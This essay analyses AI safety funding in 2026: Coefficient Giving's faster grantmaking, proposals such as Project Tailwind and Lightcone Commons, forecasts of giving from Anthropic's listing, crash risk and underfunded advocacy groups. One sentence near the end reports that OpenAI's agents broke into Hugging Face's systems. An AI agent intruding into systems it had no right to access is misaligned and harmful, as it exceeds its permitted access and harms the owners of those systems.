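Buhl had asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less. Suppose a grantmaker can approve 20 projects a year after thorough checks, with two turning out badly, or 40 after lighter checks, with eight turning out badly. Lighter checks produce 32 good grants instead of 18. If the bad grants only waste money that would otherwise sit idle, the funder should choose lighter checks. If they do harm, thorough checks are better only when the average bad grant does more than 2.3 times as much harm as the average good one does good.

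Thorough checks do better if money is scarce. With enough money for only 20 grants, lighter checks would give 16 good ones and thorough checks would give 18. So the careful investigations that suited Open Philanthropy in 2023, when it was trying to conserve money, were a poor fit for a year when it wanted to spend $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving seems to have reached the same conclusion. In spring 2026 it ran a project to speed up its grantmaking, which led it to shorten investigations and remove steps that caused delays. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

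Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The hiring round that Muehlhauser advertised can't explain much of the increase, because applicants were still getting rejections in late June. Faster procedures and much larger grants are likelier causes, which means that part of the shortage in May came from how Coefficient Giving used its existing staff.

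Coefficient Giving still described staff time as the main limit on what it could do. Both can be true because simpler procedures help most with large grants to groups the staff already know, but they don't produce a founder for a project nobody has proposed. Coefficient Giving regards the amount it commits as only a rough sign of progress, and no one will be able to tell for some time whether the August grants were as good as earlier ones.

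David T had also suggested saving staff time by paying outside experts to review applications part-time, as many other funders do. The website grantmaking.ai tried something similar with a $1 million round that summer. According to Manifund, which distributed the money, successful applicants would receive $5,000 to $50,000 each, enough for 20 to 200 grants. The reviewers were Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Abramovitch, who doubted that grantmakers were scarce. They planned to finish about two weeks after the main deadline. David T acknowledged that independent reviewers are hard to find in a small field. Kidd, for instance, runs a programme whose graduates are natural applicants.

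### Four alternatives to hiring

Funders and their critics also tried or proposed changes that depend less on hiring grantmakers, each based on a different assumption about what is scarce. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, built Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share evaluators. Others wanted to separate designing a project from choosing who runs it, or to pay for results instead of plans.

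| Remedy | What it assumes is scarce | When it would disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hire grantmakers | Time to assess and create grants | Good founders don't exist, or recruits would have done more elsewhere |
| Project Tailwind | People willing and able to found organisations | Submissions pile up faster than staff can judge them |
| Lightcone Commons | Trusted judgement that many donors can use | Evaluators are the same few busy people |
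| Separate design from leadership | People who have both a good plan and the ability to run it | Nobody capable wants to carry out someone else's plan |
| Pay for results | Ability to pick winners in advance | Nobody can define or measure the result |

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind began in September 2026. *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and describes talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder. The *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for the biggest plans. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, which removes the obstacle that Vipul Naik blamed for much of the apparent shortage of people.

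Eight months after its governance call closed, Coefficient Giving was again inviting the public to apply, but it promised applicants less attention this time. Software discards submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI or that seem to be AI-generated, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer everyone. This saves staff time but loses some good founders, perhaps including people who used AI to polish their English. Referrals and scouts should find some of them, but will favour people whom somebody in the field already knows.

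Donors on Lightcone Commons can see every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. Those who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in that round. If one donor is giving $8 million and another $2 million, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 towards a $100,000 grant that both want. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that this rule is meant to keep donors from relying on each other to fund popular projects. Each donor would rather let someone else pay for such a project and save their own money for things that only they care about, so good projects can be underfunded even when several donors like them.

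The platform therefore addresses a shortage of coordination as well as judgement. It could help with Muehlhauser's first reason for funding gaps, because a group that wants several donors can reach them with one application. It also imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, which should reduce duplicated work.

Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2 per cent of the money that donors allocate through them and takes another 3 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was one of the evaluators and calls the platform excellent, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the first round was supposed to distribute about $20 million. If donors relied on evaluators for all of it, the evaluators would share about $400,000, which could pay for a useful amount of part-time work but only two or three full-time salaries. Payment by volume also gives evaluators a reason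 to recommend what donors will like, although donors who can read the evaluators' reasoning have some protection against this.

The third idea is to divide up the work of an ordinary applicant, who has to find a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and be the right person to run it. Plenty of people can do one of these well. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accepts project proposals from people who don't expect to lead them, pays $10,000 for each one it publishes and helps find a leader. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to look for neglected problems and plan projects around them.

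Under both arrangements, people outside the funder would do the strategy work, which is the slowest part of active grantmaking. A grantmaker would then only have to judge whether a candidate could carry out a plan that experts had already examined. But Buhl's doubt applies even more strongly here, because the founder would be taking over a stranger's plan. The best founders may insist on changing it, and the funder would then have to assess the project again.

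Paying for results would eliminate most advance judgements. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed vehicle to space twice within two weeks. The organisers only had to check whether the flights had taken place, not predict which team would succeed. Similarly, in an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidise purchases of any product that meets a published standard, as five governments and the Gates Foundation did for pneumococcal vaccines in 2007.

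Prizes would suit some AI safety work. A donor could pay anyone who reproduced the main result of an important paper or built a test that met a detailed specification. But Project Tailwind warns founders that the outcome they want, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure", and a prize based on a poor substitute would attract people who are good at winning the prize. Think tanks and field-building programmes would be especially hard to fund with prizes because their effects are slow and indirect.

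Prizes also use a lot of labour. By 2004, 26 teams had together spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari prize. Admirers of prizes count this as a tenfold return on the donor's money. But in a field short of experienced researchers, 25 teams could spend years on a problem that another team solves. The donor would save a few grantmakers some time but take up the time of many more researchers.

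## 2026: new AI wealth and the work still short of money

Coefficient Giving struggled to find staff to hand out about $1 billion in 2026, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. Wealth from AI companies may soon fund far more giving. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, the 80 per cent of their equity that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away is worth $112 billion, KQED reports. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by the middle of the year, which is less than five per cent of the value of the founders' pledges.

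### Pledged, saleable and donated

A charity can't use a pledge to hire anyone until the donor is free to sell or transfer the shares and then decides who should get the money. In early December 2026, most of the new wealth had not reached either stage.

| Source | Approximate value | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders keep a promise that has no legal force |
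| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Shareholders approve it |
| Anthropic employees' giving | $60 billion, a guess from May | Most of their shares become transferable in spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion to $220 billion | The foundation turns shares into grants |

Even the $112 billion figure for the founders' pledges is an estimate. If 80 per cent of their equity is worth that much, they own about 9.3 per cent of the company together, or 1.3 per cent each. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in early 2026, cites a Forbes estimate of 1.8 per cent each, which would make the pledges worth about $151 billion at the listing price.

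Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and plans to give it 5 per cent of the company's shares if shareholders approve. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, notes that the announcement didn't say when shareholders would decide or how the fund would be governed. The fund may not do much for AI safety. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep its safety research inside the company and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. The only example Anthropic gave was AI's effect on jobs.

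Donations from Anthropic's 5,300 employees are harder to predict. About half take part in its donation-matching scheme, which matched some early staff's donations three to one. In February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, so some of them already have cash. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Past fortunes are a mixed guide to how much of this wealth will reach charities. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge fifteen years ago and MacKenzie Scott's donations more recently, and predicts that the new wealth will change less than people think. David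 Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that Anthropic's donors would eventually keep their word, but that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy.

Much of the money will go to other causes. KQED describes charities preparing for donations to fight extreme poverty and study wild animal welfare. It also reports that at least one Anthropic co-founder planned to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

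### Thirty-seven billion dollars a year

The most widely quoted forecast is from *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay Nan Ransohoff (2026) wrote in May while working for the payments company Stripe. She added $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees to get $370 billion. She then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10 per cent a year, or $37 billion. She estimated that the annual figure would be closer to $100 billion if both companies doubled in value and the donors raised their target to 15 per cent.

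Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and so far only Anthropic has. Berger's figure isn't much of a check on Ransohoff's, because both depend on the value of the same two companies.

Ransohoff valued Anthropic at $900 billion. At the higher listing price, the founders' pledges are worth $112 billion and her figure for employees rises proportionally, to $100 billion, which brings the annual total to about $43 billion. The new fund could add $7.5 billion. But Olson puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $130 billion, which implies a much lower valuation of OpenAI than Ransohoff's. Using that figure lowers the total to about $34 billion, excluding the new fund.

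The 10 per cent spending rate matters more than any of these adjustments. Ransohoff defends it by noting that American foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent a year and donor-advised funds, accounts for setting money aside for charity, pay out 20 to 25 per cent. But those rates apply to money donors have already handed over. By Benjamin Todd's estimates, effective altruist donors in 2021 were spending less than 1 per cent of the money they had committed. At 1 per cent, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion a year for all causes combined.

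Ransohoff was more worried about whether donors would find enough to support. American charities receive about $600 billion a year, and she thought they could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble. But $50 billion would pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, and far fewer exist that these donors would find compelling. If the donors don't find enough, she expects them to keep the money. She concluded that the sector would lack both talented people and organisations.

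This shortage depends on what the donors want to fund, and some people who work with charities resent the idea that there is one. *Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector* describes its writer's and colleagues' scepticism about donors who prize speed and talent and doubt that existing charities can use money on this scale. The United States has more than a million charities, most of them tiny, and many could spend another $250,000 right away. That argument works for food banks but doesn't help much in AI safety, where donors have only several dozen nonprofits to choose from.

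### Could AI safety use a tenth of it?

As an illustration, suppose a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety and each worker cost $300,000 a year, including overheads. That $3.7 billion would pay for about 12,000 people for a year. Marcus Abramovitch estimates that the whole field had about 1,400 people in May 2026.

The next table varies the share that goes to AI safety. The last column shows how long a field of 1,400 would take to add that many people if it kept growing at 40 per cent a year, its approximate rate since 2022.

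| Share going to AI safety | Money per year | Extra workers at $300,000 each | Time to add them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 million | 1,200 | 1.9 years |
| 5% | $1.85 billion | 6,200 | 5 years |
| 10% | $3.7 billion | 12,300 | 6.8 years |

The field could probably cope at 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, hiring all of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 would still leave about 10,000 posts empty. If each manager supervised 5 to 10 researchers, the new workforce would need 1,100 to 2,100 managers, about as many people as now work in AI safety in any role.

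It isn't clear which row is most realistic. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for more than half of Ransohoff's total, and she assumes it will want to spend $22 billion a year. Manifund expected it to give AI safety $250 million in 2026, which would be about 1 per cent of that. Anthropic's founders and staff seem likely to give AI safety a larger share, since many of them joined a company that presents itself as focused on safety. 80,000 Hours thinks the field could receive about $5 billion a year if Ransohoff is right, which is nearly 14 per cent of her lower figure.

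Donors can also spend money without hiring many people, by buying computing power, offering prizes or paying more for the researchers they most want. But even if computing and higher salaries raised the cost per worker to $1 million, $3.7 billion would pay for 3,700 people, more than twice the present field. Somebody would also have to assess the grants, and funders had only a few dozen grantmakers when they were spending far less.

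If even a twentieth of the money arrives within a few years, the field as a whole will find it much easier to raise money than to hire. Additional dollars would still help, but each would achieve less, and people who could start or manage a good organisation would become even more valuable.

### Giving before the money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that a dollar should do more good now if money will be plentiful later. Kaufman runs a biosecurity project and usually gives away half his income, and he was considering using some of his savings to give more.

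Kaufman's example is a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A supporter with $200,000 can give it all now or give half each year. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's budget by 9 per cent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year raises that year's budget by only 1 per cent. Kaufman thought the best early gifts helped organisations prepare to use more money. He knew from running his own project that expansion takes time, and wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

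One commenter doubted that the large funders could have misjudged the timing so badly. The commenter argued that if money were going to be much less useful in 2026, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell should already have moved spending forward until the difference disappeared. The commenter also calculated that a tenfold increase in effective altruist giving would bring it to $9 billion a year, or 3 per cent of Anthropic's $300 billion valuation at the time. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a funder can bring spending forward only if it has staff to make the grants, and Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that it was short of staff. Kaufman also pointed out that charities grow better when their income rises smoothly, so early money can help them even if later money remains useful.

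Other commenters questioned whether the money would come at all. One gave Anthropic a 50 per cent chance of never listing its shares. Another had noticed that people who become rich before 40 rarely give away millions soon afterwards, and expected many donors to find reasons to keep money they had once meant to give. Kaufman himself said that the company could fail, that there could be a long delay, and that the new donors' tastes could differ from his.

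Despite these doubts, giving early is the better bet as long as the chance of a windfall is above about 10 per cent. This estimate assumes that a charity's output rises with the logarithm of its budget, so that each 1 per cent increase is worth about the same whatever the budget. If the windfall doesn't come and other donors give another $1 million next year, the supporter who gave everything now has lost very little, because the second $100,000 raised this year's budget by 9 per cent and would have raised next year's by 10 per cent.

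If the alternative to a windfall is a crash in which other donors halve their giving to $500,000, then holding back $100,000 would raise next year's budget by 20 per cent, and giving early makes sense only if the chance of a windfall is above about 55 per cent. Kaufman's argument therefore holds up well against doubts about the founders' generosity but less well against doubts about the company's share price, because a fall in AI shares could also hurt existing donors.

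The listing came sooner than many people expected, as the prediction market Kaufman cited had a median date of June 2027. But a year after he wrote, most employees still couldn't donate their shares, so his "next year" was too early for them. A donor in December 2026 faces much the same choice. Since then, Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its spending, which weakens the case for giving quickly to the groups it supports.

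Much also depends on the cause. One reader noted that a supporter of Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, shouldn't expect any help from Anthropic's listing. Someone who favours interpretability research should expect a lot of new money and could prepare by paying to train people. The reason to give to Pause AI is that other donors may never come, which applies in any year.

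### Another surplus that depends on share prices

In 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruist causes, with 85 per cent coming from Good Ventures and FTX's founders. The new pledges are spread across seven founders and several thousand employees who can each choose where to give, so no single person's change of mind will do as much damage as Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy did. But nearly all of them hold Anthropic shares, so a sharp fall in the share price would make them poorer at the same time.

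Austin Chen raised this problem in a list of questions for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026, which he published in November. He asked about the chance of an 80 per cent crash and how much of the field's existing funding also depends on AI. He suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and KQED reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. If that nonprofit still holds the shares, two of AI safety's largest sources of money could shrink for the same reason.

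A crash would probably be less destructive than the collapse of FTX. Transformer points out that Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. Kaufman told the outlet that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from shares that employees had honestly earned, whereas some FTX grantees had to worry about returning their grants. An 80 per cent fall from the listing price would still leave the founders' pledges worth about $22 billion, roughly what Todd thought Good Ventures had committed in 2021.

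For an organisation, though, the size of the remaining fortune matters less than how quickly spending has grown. Suppose donors had expanded AI safety to the 12,000 people in the illustration, then cut spending in line with an 80 per cent fall in their wealth. They could pay about 2,500 people, and nearly 10,000 would lose their jobs, seven times as many as now work in the field. A field that expanded more slowly and kept some money in reserve would lose far fewer.

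Donors could protect charities by selling shares early and keeping the proceeds in safer investments, or by paying several years of a grant at once, but they may not want to. Transformer reported in early 2026 that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, because many of them thought the company was worth more than its price. A donor who expects rapid AI progress has reason to keep the shares and to want the money spent soon, and it is hard to do both fully.

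A crash could wipe out the donors' wealth even while AI progress continued. In Chen's example, the government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a competitor's chatbot, and progress would continue, perhaps at a company that cared less about safety. A price war could have a similar effect if better and cheaper AI destroyed the profits that were supposed to pay for making it safe. One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled, but this applies only to crashes caused by slower progress.

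The same dependence affects who can check the AI companies. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Stan argues that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This slightly overstates the case for 2026, when much of the money still came from Facebook wealth, but it could become true once Anthropic's staff can donate.

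### Groups the new donors may avoid

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects Anthropic's donors to favour organisations that test AI models, do technical alignment research or write practical rules for AI companies. It thinks Pause AI, the campaign group Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much of their money.

Self-interest could explain this. A shareholder who funded a successful campaign to halt AI development would reduce the value of their own shares. But the donors may also sincerely prefer a different approach. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has argued for helping companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Someone who believes that would fund a testing organisation ahead of a protest group even if they owned no shares, so the protest group goes without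 money under either explanation.

Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it because Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests. Her group would benefit from the money, and outsiders can't observe Coefficient Giving's motives. Good Ventures had also stopped supporting several areas with no obvious connection to Anthropic's profits, such as outreach to high-school students, so we don't need a conflict of interest to explain why some groups are left out.

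Some groups, such as METR, turn down the money themselves. Transformer reports that Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies, and that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. A rule like METR's protects a group's reputation but excludes some of the field's richest donors. METR's founder says it can still raise plenty, but a less famous auditor with the same rule might struggle.

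Political work faces legal barriers too. American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts (501(c)(3) organisations) may do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. A commenter on Kaufman's post noted that a lot of Anthropic equity is pledged to 501(c)(3) organisations. Anthropic has also promised that the shares in its Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. So the largest pools of new money are poorly suited to campaigns for new laws.

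Some political work is not short of money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. In early 2026, Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to the campaigns of four such politicians. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000, more than his income for the year, mostly to political causes. AI company staff have supported candidates who want moderate regulation, but few have publicly supported organisations that want the companies to stop.

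### Grassroots groups

Grassroots groups organise members of the public to protest, contact politicians and talk to their neighbours about AI. Vael Gates surveyed these groups in November and, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), called both the charitable and the political ones "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thought the chance to slow AI down might not last long, and that groups always short of money learn to avoid ambitious plans even when they have a good opportunity.

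The groups themselves wrote most of the descriptions in Gates' survey, and nobody checked their claims independently. The survey is an informed appeal for money by someone sympathetic to the work, as Gates has worked full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded the group Humans in Control. It gives Gates' personal views, but Gates does not endorse every group or tactic in it.

It also doesn't quite establish a funding constraint. Grassroots groups could receive much less than research groups because funders think another dollar does less good there, and comparing budgets can't show whether the funders are right. Better evidence would be a list of organisers ready to start, with what each would cost and what similar organisers had achieved. In the title of the survey, Gates asks for volunteers as well as money, so some groups may be short of both.

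In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours argues for public pressure from outside these groups. He says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but that few people treat it as one of their most important concerns. Politicians fear public opinion, so he thinks they would act if more voters cared strongly. If he is right, grassroots work could be very valuable. However, he doesn't claim that these groups are short of money, and much of what he asks of readers is time.

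Some funders also worry that paying for partisan groups would turn AI safety into a cause of the left or the right and make the other side hostile. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that this doesn't happen with popular issues. President Trump retreated on tariffs because the policy was unpopular, even though the criticism was fiercely partisan. When Bernie Sanders came out against a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wing commentators agreed with him while insulting him. garrison also thinks that groups rarely refuse money from a donor who supports their opponents too, and compares this to companies giving to both American parties.

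These examples are hand-picked, and two of them concern people objecting to something a government or company was already doing. garrison admits that stopping AI development would require politicians to accept a cost to the stock market. garrison also makes an exception for donors who are famous partisans, which may matter here. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and that a former official mocked a 2010 blog post by Anthropic's chief executive about how to compare the deaths of infants and adults. A conservative group might well hesitate to take money from Anthropic's founders that it would happily take from an unknown donor.

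Grantmakers may also find campaigns hard to judge if most of their experience is in research. One critic took a quick census of the AI safety grantmaking staff at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, while arguing that traditional foundations are often much better at choosing between projects within a cause. A grantmaker's CV doesn't show whether a particular campaign deserved a grant, but a funder could test its own judgement by hiring a few people who have run successful campaigns to reassess the groups it turned down.

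Most of the shares held by Anthropic's employees will stay locked up until spring, so for now the employees can't do much to relieve any shortage. Gates thought extra money would be useful within weeks rather than months. A donor who agrees would have to act before spring, with money from another source.
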